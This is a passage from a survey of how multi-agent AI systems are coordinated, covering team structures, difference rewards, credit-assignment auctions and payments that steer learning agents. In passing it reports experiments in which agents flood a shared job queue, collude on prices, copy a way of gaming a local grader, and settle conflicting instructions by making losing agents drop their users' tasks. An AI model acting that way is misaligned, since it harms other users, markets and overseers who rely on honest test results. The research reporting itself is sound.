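| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. The central team improved on the single agent by 80.8% and the peers by 74.5%, so most of the gain came from dividing the work rather than from having one agent in charge. Peers were the best arrangement for web research, where it helps to explore in several directions at once, but their gain there was only 9.2%.

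In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every team did worse than a single agent. The drop ranged from 39% for teams that mixed central and peer coordination to 70% for independent agents. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in place and crafts the wall. A centrally coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. With a fixed token budget, every message between agents leaves fewer tokens for the task.

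Kim and colleagues' budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, which may exaggerate the burden of communication. Anthropic's flaw search used about 600,000 tokens per agent, and a few messages take up little of that. The models Kim and colleagues tested are also old, none newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this finding may hold for newer models too. Better models exceed that rate on more tasks, although the GPT-5.5 team with a lead agent on CooperBench still beat a single agent that had passed 56% of the tasks.

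Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and central teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on token records, of how much extra work arises when coordination fails, not of how many more answers are wrong. Averaged over all the tasks, independent agents failed 63% of the time, central teams 54% and a single agent 53%, so independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. An orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas nobody checks the independent agents, but the two groups differ far less in failure rate than in error amplification.

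### Many copies, one choice

In an early version of Anthropic's game project, 30 agents started at the same time, and each had to name a branch, a separate line of work on the code. Eighteen chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half the agents chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

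Synchronised responses are harmless when they produce two stories with the same title, but they cause problems when agents compete for something scarce. Suppose 100 agents share a service that can handle 60 of them, and each has an even chance of asking for it. If they decide independently, about 50 ask, and more than 60 ask only about 2% of the time. If they all make the same decision, either nobody asks or all 100 do, so the service is overloaded half the time. Average demand is 50 in both cases. In general, for *N* agents that each ask with probability *p*, the variance of demand is *Np*(1 − *p*) when they decide independently and *N*²*p*(1 − *p*) when they all decide the same way, which is *N* times as large.

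*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes a small case in which three agents share a resource with room for only one of them. If each agent asked for it at random a third of the time, they would overload it in 7 cases out of 27, or 25.9%. Agents with an optimistic personality in their prompts overloaded it 89% of the time. Cautious agents overloaded it 25% of the time, about the same as chance.

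The worst case in Anthropic's experiments was a job queue. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

If repeating a request is free and might get a job accepted first, each agent has a reason to ask as often as it can. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, and adds that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. It does not describe a priority rule or a charge for requests. A priority rule could give each job one place in the queue, based on urgency or waiting time, however often its agent asked. A small fee per request would make constant asking expensive, while a price per accepted job would favour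 the most valuable jobs.

Fees need to be set carefully, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In their experiment, agents A, B and C each had to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage on one processor, which had only 20 cheap hours. An agent that finished a stage could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this move was free, A and C tended to promote each other and finish both stages, leaving no cheap hours for B. When it cost $80, their alliance usually lasted only one exchange.

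The fee did check monopoly, as Huang and colleagues say, but it also reduced the amount of finished work. In the pattern they describe, only A completed both stages. That left four cheap hours, too few for B's first stage, and B could not afford the expensive ones. If no agent jumped the queue, the three first stages would take up 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could pay for its second stage. The alliance was unfair to B, but it finished two jobs, compared with one in the pattern described above and none without queue-jumping.

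Information can make agents all react the same way at once, as a price can with household devices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), adding a warning to a daily broadcast made copies of one model crowd onto one road, even though some could have gained by switching.

One remedy is to show agents less of what the others are doing. In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) gave swarms of 32 coding agents a hard optimisation problem. When every agent could see all the others' programs and scores, they copied the best one, and over half of them were soon working on versions of a single program. Once an agent found a way to game the local grader, nearly all the others copied it, and over 90% of the late gains disappeared on hidden tests. Agents that could see only three or six others kept more variety. After the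 fully visible swarms stalled, these swarms gained 5 to 16 times more on the hidden tests. Bakker ran each condition only three or four times, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact ratios.

A steerer can also change the task so that identical agents work on different problems. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that got stuck when their compiler had to handle the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had an existing compiler handle most of the kernel and left a random selection of files to the new one, so the agents worked on different bugs in different files without anyone assigning them.

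### When identical agents agree

Making the same choice helps when agents need to agree. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six robots on a grid, where each had to reach a different goal. A language model ranked the goals for each robot, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. If two robots wanted the same goal, each one's model separately chose which robot should get it. If the choices matched, the conflict was resolved. Otherwise the models tried once more, and if they still disagreed, a random draw decided.

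In one example, robot 1 is three steps from the contested goal and five from another, while robot 2 is four and eight steps away from them. A rule that always favours the lower-numbered robot makes robot 2 travel eight steps. If both models choose robot 2 for the contested goal, every robot arrives within five steps.

Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and the best, Gemma 4 12B, in 99%. The other two, both Llama models, agreed in 61% and 71%. With every model, the robots finished sooner on average than under the lower-number rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. All seven models are small enough to run on a single computer, so the ability does not require a leading system.

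This is evidence that a shared goal can replace negotiation, but the experiment's design made coordination easier. The robots need different goals, and copies of one model would be bad at choosing differently. Sinishaw and colleagues instead asked which robot should have the contested goal, a question with one right answer. They also gave every model the distances and the payoff of each possible agreement, so the models could read off the best choice. The lower-number rule is an arbitrary priority signal, so beating it does not show that the agents would beat an order based on the robots' distances.

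Agreement is less valuable when the agents know different things. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates or properties. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while each fact favouring the better one was known to only one agent. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups shared a goal and could talk, but most settled on what everyone already believed.

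### Goals that conflict

Whoever steers the agents sometimes wants them to pursue separate aims, as in a market. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

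Anthropic counts this price matching as collusion too. But fierce competition could also make prices equal, by driving them all down to about 10, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were. Huang and colleagues ran a similar game in which sellers could message each other. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or stayed at 15 or more, against a cost of 10. One of five runs met this test under the basic instructions, none of five when the sellers were advised to think long-term, and three of five when they were also given a patient personality. Five runs per condition is very few. If Anthropic's reading is right, closing private channels will not be enough to prevent collusion, and whoever runs the market may have to change what the public board reveals.

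Conflicting instructions are harder to deal with. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other at the start. It ran this test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out or with no settlement.

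A truce cannot satisfy all three instructions, because the program can end up in only one language. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest, and the losers gave up their users' tasks. This was peaceful, but the users might have preferred to decide for themselves. In many of the truces, the agents asked a human to step in, which seems better when the instructions are at fault.

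### Stepping in when it matters

A steerer can also set a goal, watch the work and intervene only when the agents lose track of the goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to do this for agents that answer questions by searching. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has already found the actress it needs to identify but runs three more searches about the same film.

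At each step, the steering agent first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement of whether an intervention could change the outcome. It reasons at length and writes something only if the estimate is high enough. In a team, it can attach a note of guidance to a message or send the message back for another attempt. The next agent can judge a note for itself, so a note is less like a command than sending the message back.

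To teach the model when to step in, Shen and colleagues took moments from earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, let the runs finish and compared the results with runs left alone. The importance of a moment *s* is

*q*(*s*) = (1/*G*) × Σ |*Rⱼ* − *b*|,

where *G* is the number of interventions tried, *Rⱼ* is the average reward after intervention *j*, and *b* is the average reward without any. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, a moment also counts as important if interventions there do harm. A second part of the training favours the interventions that improve the result.

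On seven sets of questions, the trained steering agent raised the average score from 42.7 to 49.4 out of 100, intervening 0.93 times per task. Without training, it raised the score by only 1.8 points. The same model raised the score less when Shen and colleagues trained it to plan the search beforehand or check the answer afterwards, so the timing of the help seems to matter.

In a team of five specialised agents, an untrained steering agent that intervened at every handover lowered the score by 7.1 points compared with no steering, and more than doubled the number of turns the team took. A trained steering agent that also intervened at every handover raised the score by 5.3 points.

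For a single agent, each intervention helped most when interventions were rare, but the total gain was largest, at 17.1 points, when the steering agent intervened as often as possible. The searching agents ran on small models, which probably made more mistakes for the steering agent to correct than a leading model would. The training also depended on questions with known answers, so that Shen and colleagues could score every run and reward the interventions that helped.

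## Turning a shared goal into a reward for each agent

Shen and colleagues trained one extra agent to keep a team working towards its goal. A designer who trains the whole team can instead build the shared goal into each agent's reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The reward is an unusually strong incentive because the agent has no aims of its own that compete with it.

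The obvious reward is the group's total score, usually written *G*. Each agent can then increase its own reward only by increasing the group's score, but it may take a very long time to learn how. Suppose each of 100 agents can either add 1 to *G* or subtract 1, and all of them choose at random. An agent that switches from the harmful action to the useful one raises *G* by 2. But the other 99 agents' choices move *G* up and down by about 10, so the agent would have to try each action about 200 times to see the difference clearly.

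### What a better reward needs

In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, Wolpert and Tumer treat this as a design problem. Each agent will try to maximise its own payoff, so the designer should choose payoffs that lead the whole group to do well. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) set out two requirements they call factoredness and learnability.

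Factoredness means alignment with the group. If one agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs, its reward must rise exactly when *G* rises. Learnability is how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own behaviour, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's. Using *G* as every agent's reward gives perfect alignment but poor learnability. Rewarding each agent with a share of what its own part of the system produces makes learning easier, but it can reward agents for making the group worse off.

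The difference reward meets both requirements. It starts from *G*, which is already aligned. Subtracting an amount that agent *i* cannot influence leaves *i*'s comparison between its own actions unchanged. The useful amount to subtract is the score the group would have had without *i*, because most of the noise from the other agents then appears in both terms and cancels:

*Dᵢ* = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents without *i*).

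If *i* switches from action *a* to action *b* and nobody else moves, the subtracted term stays the same, so

*Dᵢ*(*b*) − *Dᵢ*(*a*) = *G*(*b*, others) − *G*(*a*, others).

The agent gains exactly what the group gains. In the example with 100 agents, *Dᵢ* is +1 or −1, and one trial of each action is enough. Wolpert and colleagues call this the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

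### Three users or four

Suppose a shared facility produces a total value of *n* when *n* agents use it, if *n* is at most 3, and 6 − *n* if *n* is larger. Agents that don't use it receive nothing.

| Users | Group score *G* | Difference reward per user | Equal share of *G* per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

With four users, *G* is 2, but it would rise to 3 if any one of them left. Each user's difference reward is therefore −1, so any one of them would do better by leaving. With three users, *G* is 3 and would fall to 2 if one left, so each receives +1 and has a reason to stay. If users instead split *G* equally, a fourth would join because it would gain 0.5, even though the group would lose 1.

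The difference reward gives all four users −1 although only one needs to leave, so it doesn't determine which one should go. If all four leave at once, *G* falls to zero. Wolpert and colleagues' definition of alignment doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one agent changing at a time. Some randomness helps. If each user leaves with probability ¼, exactly one leaves 42% of the time, and the average score rises from 2 to about 2.4.

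### The El Farol bar

The economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem has the same structure. People decide each night whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. If most of them expect a quiet night, they go and the bar is packed. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that choices that are rational for each person defeat the goal of maximising the group's total enjoyment.

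In Wolpert and colleagues' version, each of 168 agents chooses one night a week to visit the bar. A night with *y* visitors gives a total enjoyment of *y* × *e*^(−*y*/6), which peaks at six visitors. There are therefore four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold over the seven nights. Each agent estimates the reward for each night and updates that estimate after going. It picks nights at random, favouring those with high estimates, and its choices become less random over time.

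The researchers compared three rewards, averaging the results over 50 runs. In one version of the problem all nights counted equally towards *G*, and in another only one night counted. The last column of the table comes from a typical example at week 2,000.

| Reward | Time to converge, one night counts | Time to converge, all nights count | Weekly score, all nights count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score *G* | 1,250 weeks | 6,500 weeks | 6.01 |
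| Difference reward | roughly 250–300 weeks | under 220 weeks | 13.05 |
| Equal share of the night's enjoyment | got worse over time | got worse over time | 3.25 |

Agents rewarded with an equal share always prefer a quieter night, so they spread out until every night has about 24 visitors and is too crowded to enjoy. With difference rewards, six agents went on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all went on the seventh. A seventh agent joining one of the six-agent nights would lower that night's total by about 0.03, so that agent's reward would be slightly negative. Removing one agent from the crowd of 132 would barely change that night's total, so each agent there gets a reward close to zero and has no reason to move.

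Agents rewarded with *G* also reached the best outcome eventually, so the difference reward's advantage here is speed. This advantage should matter more in large groups. Wolpert and colleagues found that *G* worked well with few agents but worse as the number of agents grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected. The difference reward also requires less information, since each agent's reward depends only on attendance on its own night. Still, this is a very simple world, in which agents affect each other only by taking up room.

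### Why improvement can stop too early

A game is a potential game if a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. If agents take turns making changes that improve their own payoffs, each change raises the potential, so no combination of actions can recur. If the number of possible combinations is finite, the changes must eventually stop, at an equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a short proof that difference rewards turn any shared goal into a potential game with *G* as the potential.

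The agents may stop at a poor equilibrium, though. For example, suppose two drones are photographing sites after a flood. Drone 1 can reach a bridge worth 10 or a dam worth 11. Drone 2 can reach the same dam or a car park worth 1. A second photograph of the same site adds nothing. If drone 1 takes the dam and drone 2 the car park, the total is 12. Drone 1 would lose 1 by switching to the bridge, and drone 2 would lose 1 by switching to the dam, which drone 1 already covers. Neither switches, although the total would be 21 if both did.

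Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017) show in *Multiagent Coverage Problems* that, in problems of this kind, rewarding every agent with *G* guarantees only half of the best possible value at the worst equilibrium. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) notes that difference rewards have the same guarantee. *Compensation Design* (2026) finds nearly the same guarantee for payments based on marginal contributions, provided each agent's cost is a small part of the budget and extra agents add less and less value.

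Other rewards can raise the value guaranteed in the worst equilibrium. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider rules that pay an agent a fraction of its site's value, depending on how many agents chose that site. The rule with the highest guarantee ensures that every equilibrium is worth at least about 63% of the optimum, but even its best equilibrium may be worth only that much. Any rule of this type that always keeps the optimum as an equilibrium guarantees at most half of the optimum. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (2021) finds a similar trade-off when agents share resources that slow down with use, such as roads.

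A designer can avoid the trade-off in the coverage problem by also telling the agents roughly how much the best uncovered site is worth. Drone 1, for example, needs to know that nobody is covering the bridge. With this information, suitable rewards guarantee 63% of the optimum at the worst equilibrium and still keep the optimum as an equilibrium.

### Estimating the score without one agent

In the bar example, a formula gives the score without agent *i*. Most systems have no such formula, and past events can't be rerun without the agent. Wolpert and colleagues reply that the designer only needs to delete *i*'s actions from the record, leave the rest unchanged and recalculate *G*, without predicting how the other agents would have reacted.

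This shortcut can fail badly when agents influence each other directly. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested it on groups in which two "followers" always copy the night their "leader" picks. The shortcut deletes the leader's choice but keeps the followers' choices, which could never happen in practice. When the scores were chosen to make the problem as hard as possible, leaders that maximised their difference rewards drove *G* to its minimum. The researchers then had a program find agents whose choices moved together and give each such trio one joint difference reward. Performance quickly rose to the optimum, so the method can recover if the agents that depend on each other are identified.

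Each agent's contribution is easier to estimate when the agents are language models, because a program can often rerun their work. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. They rewarded the Thinker with the pair's score minus the Solver's score when answering alone. A Thinker that contributes nothing then gets no reward, whereas a shared reward could credit it for the Solver's success. In the main comparison, the method raised accuracy on a test of 500 maths problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models. On a much smaller competition test, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method used extra computation to check the Solver's solo answers, so the comparison slightly favours it.

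Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to measuring an agent's credit by removing the agent, because the agents after it then read something they would never normally read. This shifts the credit for every message the agent might have written by the same amount, so those messages can still be ranked against each other, but comparisons between agents become unreliable. Chen and colleagues instead replace one message with others the same agent could have written, let the rest of the team finish each time and compare the results.

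With four reruns per message, this method's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings from 16 separate reruns, compared with 0.29 for a model trained to predict the value of messages. A two-agent team trained using the reruns reached 82.8% accuracy on the same 500 problems, compared with 74.5% for the better of two standard methods.

The reruns are trustworthy only if the record contains everything the later agents read. Restoring the text does not undo an agent's changes to an outside database, for example. The signal can also weaken in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the opening message into halves and compared the two halves' rankings. The correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain but 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the first message made little difference to the result. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*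 (2026) adds that the computation required grows with the length of the record and the number of messages.

### A wrong goal, and agents that belong to others

Even a perfect estimate only aligns the agents with *G* as the designer wrote it. The 132 agents end up in the packed bar because total enjoyment is highest when one night takes the whole surplus. A designer who cares about those agents has chosen the wrong *G*, though nothing in the method reveals this. The remedy is to revise *G*, perhaps by adding a penalty for very crowded nights, and work out new difference rewards from it.

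The designer must also be able to set the agents' rewards. Wolpert and colleagues present this control as a strength. They contrast it with anti-monopoly laws, which have to work on people who already have their own goals. In their account, the designer of a collective controls the agents' entire "psychology" and needs no auctions to make them honest. This holds for agents that one organisation trains, but agents that belong to others keep their own payoffs, and the designer can only add payments to those.

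### Auctions that divide the credit

Later researchers did use auctions inside teams whose rewards they controlled, but for a different reason. When a team acts in sequence and scores only at the end, it is hard to tell which steps deserve the credit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this delay as a separate problem from telling the agents' contributions apart, which a difference reward addresses. An auction can handle both problems because its payments can divide credit, though auctions are usually used to divide work, for instance among robots that bid for tasks.

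Vickrey auctions and difference rewards are closely linked. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the winner values the right to act at 10, the runner-up values it at 7, and both bid honestly, the winner makes a profit of 3. This is also its difference reward, since the group gets 10 with the winner and would get 7 without it. Garrido-Merchán shows that the link extends to auctions of several items.

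Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a "society" of very simple agents on this auction. Each agent can do one thing, such as move left, and at every step they all bid for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid, acts, and in effect sells the new situation to the next winner:

profit = reward now + *γ* × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid now),

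where *γ* discounts later income. An agent that brings the group closer to its goal can therefore earn something well before the group gets there, because the next agent will pay more for a better position. Chang and Kaushik (2020), in *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, their article for general readers, compare ordinary reinforcement learning to a command economy and their own system to a market.

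Chang and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid the true long-run value of its action, and that the best action then always wins. But there are also bad equilibria. Suppose two agents' actions are worth 1 and 2, and the first agent bids 100 while the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays only the second agent's bid of 0, while the second would have to pay 100 to outbid it. Inflated bids can also create a bubble, because the previous winner receives the highest bid while the new winner pays only the second-highest.

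The solution was to give every agent a clone. If the stronger agent has a clone that bids 2, the bluff costs more than it earns. When clones bid the same amount, the buyer pays what the seller receives. In a corridor with a reward only at the far end, societies without clones failed to find the best route. The society that learned fastest had clones, and its sellers received exactly what the buyers paid. These tests used small, artificial worlds.

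### Swarms that bid for each turn

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, applied the idea to language models in October 2026. In one of their tasks, three agents called Logger, Miner and Smith have to make an iron pickaxe in Minecraft. Each agent bids between 0 and 1 at every turn, and the highest bidder acts. Its bid is also the fraction of the credit that it must pass back to the agent that acted before it. If *rₜ* is the reward at turn *t* and *bₜ* the winning bid, then

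*vₜ* = *rₜ* + *bₜ₊₁* × *vₜ₊₁*, and the agent keeps (1 − *bₜ*) × *vₜ*.

Suppose Logger wins the first turn with a bid of 0.5, Miner the second with 0.8 and Smith the third with 0.4, and the team then earns 10. Smith keeps 6 and passes 4 back to Miner. Miner keeps 0.8 and passes 3.2 back to Logger, who keeps 1.6. The remaining 1.6 disappears because nobody acted before Logger. A high bid makes an agent more likely to act but leaves it with less credit.

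Xu and colleagues train the agents' bidding on the team's total reward, not on this credit. They go back to a turn that two agents wanted, lower the winner's bid so that the runner-up acts instead, and let the task run to its end. They then train the original winner towards whichever bid gave the team the higher total reward. This comparison closely resembles a difference reward, except that the runner-up replaces the winner instead of the winner simply being removed. The swarm is therefore less of a market than the 2020 society, since its agents learn when to bid based on the group's interest rather than their own.

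On tasks held out from training, the swarms did at least twice as well as a single model with the same training compute.

| Task | Single model | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft crafting, average reward | 20.3 | 41.5 |
| Robot navigation, average reward | 0.52 | 1.23 |
| Research questions answered correctly | 9.0% | 21.0% |

Some of this gain may come from having three specialised models instead of one. Further Minecraft tests give a better idea of what the bids contribute. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained agents but replaced the bidding with other ways of choosing who acts, the best alternative scored 25.4. Agents trained with fixed turns and no bids reached only about 15. Agents trained with bids to choose who acts but random numbers to divide the credit reached about 31, compared with about 42 for the full method. Choosing the right agent for each turn thus seems to matter at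 least as much as dividing the credit well, though neither training test compares the bids with an ordinary difference reward.

The swarm also has no central agent whose failure would stop the work. Xu and colleagues ran copies of the trained agents and made them drop out at random. At a dropout rate of 90%, a swarm of twelve still averaged about 33, compared with 19 for a swarm of three.

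## Paying self-interested learners to reach a chosen outcome

Xu and colleagues could train their swarm because they controlled its agents' rewards. Someone steering other people's agents may be unable to set the agents' rewards, command them or punish them, but can still promise to pay them.

Computer scientists were studying this problem by 1994 under the name "non-absolute control". They imagined a supervisor, such as a person on Earth directing vehicles on Mars, whose subordinates would carry out orders if the payments gave each of them a reason to contribute. Monderer and Tennenholtz show in *K-Implementation* (2011, first presented in 2003) that a promise of payment can be enough even if the steerer never has to pay.

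### A promise that costs nothing

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing what the other will do. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, and a hunter who doubts that the other will hunt stag will prefer the guaranteed 3.

Now suppose the steerer promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts stag alone.

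| A hunter's choice | If the other hunts stag | If the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, without the promise | 4 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 4 | 3.1 |

With this offer in place, each hunter does better by hunting stag, whatever the other does. Both therefore hunt stag, and the steerer pays nothing, because the payment is due only to someone who hunts stag alone. Whether such a strong offer amounts to a command is a separate question.

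Monderer and Tennenholtz give a formula for the lowest price of bringing about any single outcome when the steerer knows the payoffs. The price is the sum of the most each agent could gain by being the only one to leave that outcome. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive at any other outcome. For example, suppose the steerer wants the first hunter to hunt stag and the second to hunt hare. The first gets 0 and could get 3 by switching to hare, while the second gets 3 and could get 4 by switching to stag. The price is therefore 3 + 1 = 4 per hunt.

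Steering the players to the bad equilibrium, where both hunt hare, is also free. The steerer only has to promise a little over 1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. The method therefore works just as well for a steerer with bad aims.

Promises can also give agents different roles. Difference rewards failed to do this when four users shared a facility that only three should have used. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents choose between a fast machine worth 6 and a slow one worth 4, and sharing a machine halves its value to each. The steerer promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast machine and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does better on the fast machine and the second on the slow one, whatever the other does. They choose different machines, so the steerer again pays nothing.

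A steerer may be willing to accept any of several outcomes. Despite this flexibility, finding the cheapest promises for a set of outcomes is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for all large games.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

This method assumes that agents understand the promise and never choose an action when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. Many agents instead learn from the rewards they receive. While the hunters are learning, one will sometimes hunt stag alone, and the steerer will have to pay.

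Regret is a common measure of how well such an agent learns. It is the difference between what the agent would have earned by always taking the best single action and what it actually earned. Suppose that in 100 rounds without payments, the other hunter chose stag 80 times. Always hunting stag would have earned 320 and always hunting hare 300, so an agent that earned 305 has a regret of 15. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret per round falls towards zero over time, however the others behave. Several standard learning methods have this property.

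Low regret doesn't guarantee a good result. Two agents that always hunt hare have no regret, because either would have earned nothing by hunting stag alone.

With the promise in place, however, agents with low regret learn to hunt stag. Suppose each agent's regret after *T* rounds is at most √*T*. Hunting hare now earns an agent at least 0.1 less per round than hunting stag, so it can hunt hare at most √*T*/0.1 times. In a million rounds, that is 10,000 times, or 1%. The steerer pays 3.1 whenever exactly one agent hunts stag, which happens at most 20,000 times, so the average payment is at most 0.062 per round. After only 10,000 rounds, these limits are 10% and 0.62. The average payment can therefore shrink over time even as the total grows.

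A larger promise would lower these limits. If the steerer promises 4, an agent earns at least 1 less from hunting hare than from hunting stag, whatever the other agent does. The same regret then allows fewer mistakes, so the limits after a million rounds fall to 0.1% of rounds spent hunting hare and an average payment of 0.008. Promising more than 4 doesn't lower the limit on hunting hare further, because hare still earns only 1 less than stag when the other agent hunts stag.

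### The steering problem

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) states this as a general problem. A steerer watches no-regret learners play the same game for *T* rounds and can pay them but never charge them. The steerer wants the outcomes to become indistinguishable from those of a chosen equilibrium and the average payment per round to fall to zero.

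No fixed total budget is enough to steer learners to the chosen outcome in every game. Suppose two hunters have settled on hare. To move them, the steerer must offer a lone stag hunter at least 3. One of them can occasionally hunt stag alone, take the money, and go back to hare. This may add to their regret, but a no-regret learner's total regret can keep growing if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Each payment uses up part of the budget, and once it runs out, both can hunt hare forever. Zhang and colleagues prove the result with a similar argument for a simple coordination game.

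If the total may grow, the steerer can achieve both aims. For games in which each agent makes one choice per round and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues use this rule:

| What happens in a round | Payment to an agent that follows the target | Payment to an agent that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the target | *α*, a small bonus | – |
| At least one agent departs | 1 + *α* | 0 |

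The payment of 1 compensates an agent for following the target when another agent departs from it. Such a departure can make following worse than some other action, but never by more than 1. If nobody else departs, an agent gains nothing by departing, because the target is an equilibrium. In both cases, the bonus makes following better than any other action by at least *α*.

Each departure therefore adds at least *α* to an agent's regret. If its regret is at most *R*, it can depart at most *R*/*α* times. A larger bonus allows fewer departures, but the steerer pays it even when everyone follows the target. With *n* agents, the average payment to each is at most about

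*α* + *nR*/(*αT*).

Setting *α* to about the square root of *nR*/*T* balances the two terms. If regret grows like √*T*, the limits on departures and average payments both shrink like *T*^(−1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds.

The limit on the average payment in Zhang and colleagues' theorem shrinks slowly. For two agents with a regret of √*T* after *T* rounds, it is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.18 after a million, in a game where an agent can earn at most 1 per round without payments. The limits for the stag hunt shrink faster because stag beats hare by a fixed margin, while the theorem's rule must also work for equilibria where an agent would do equally well by switching strategies.

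To apply the rule, the steerer must know the range of the payoffs, a limit on the agents' regret and that the target is an equilibrium, but doesn't need the exact payoffs to set the payments. Choosing a good target may require much more knowledge.

The steerer must also see who followed the target. That is easy when every agent makes one visible choice, but in a game with several stages, such as poker, the steerer may see only the moves agents actually made, not what they would have done in other situations. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the steerer sees only those moves, no fixed cap on payments per round is enough for all games.

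The paper's example is a stag hunt with *n* hunters in which a random draw usually selects a single hunter to choose and only sometimes lets them all choose in turn. If the steerer rewards stag when a hunter chooses alone, the payments must continue even after everyone has switched to stag. A payment in one other situation would help without having to continue, but that situation is so rare that the payment would have to exceed about *n*/2 to make a difference. Steering works again if the payment cap can rise with the number of rounds, *T*. The upper bound on average payments then shrinks only like *T*^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

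Payments alone may also fail when the target requires agents to choose at random. Suppose two agents each gain 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and the steerer wants each to choose as if by tossing a coin. Payments that shrink to zero cannot keep them choosing this way. The steerer can solve this by tossing the coins itself and privately recommending an action to each agent. Following the recommendation is a fixed strategy, so the steerer can reward it like any other fixed strategy.

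### Outcomes that need a payment every round

A target outcome that is not an equilibrium costs more to maintain than one that is. If an agent could gain 1 per round by switching to another action, staying adds 1 per round to its regret unless the steerer pays it the difference. A no-regret learner will therefore not stay for long without continuing payments.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) examines whether information can replace these payments. In the paper's game, two players decide each round whether to invest, without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. The steerer knows the conditions and sends both players a signal, using a rule announced in advance.

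Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely. If both players invest, each gains 2 in good conditions and loses 4 in bad ones. A player that doesn't invest gets 0. Signals can encourage the players to invest when conditions are good. But they can't get both to invest every time, because each would then lose 1 per round on average.

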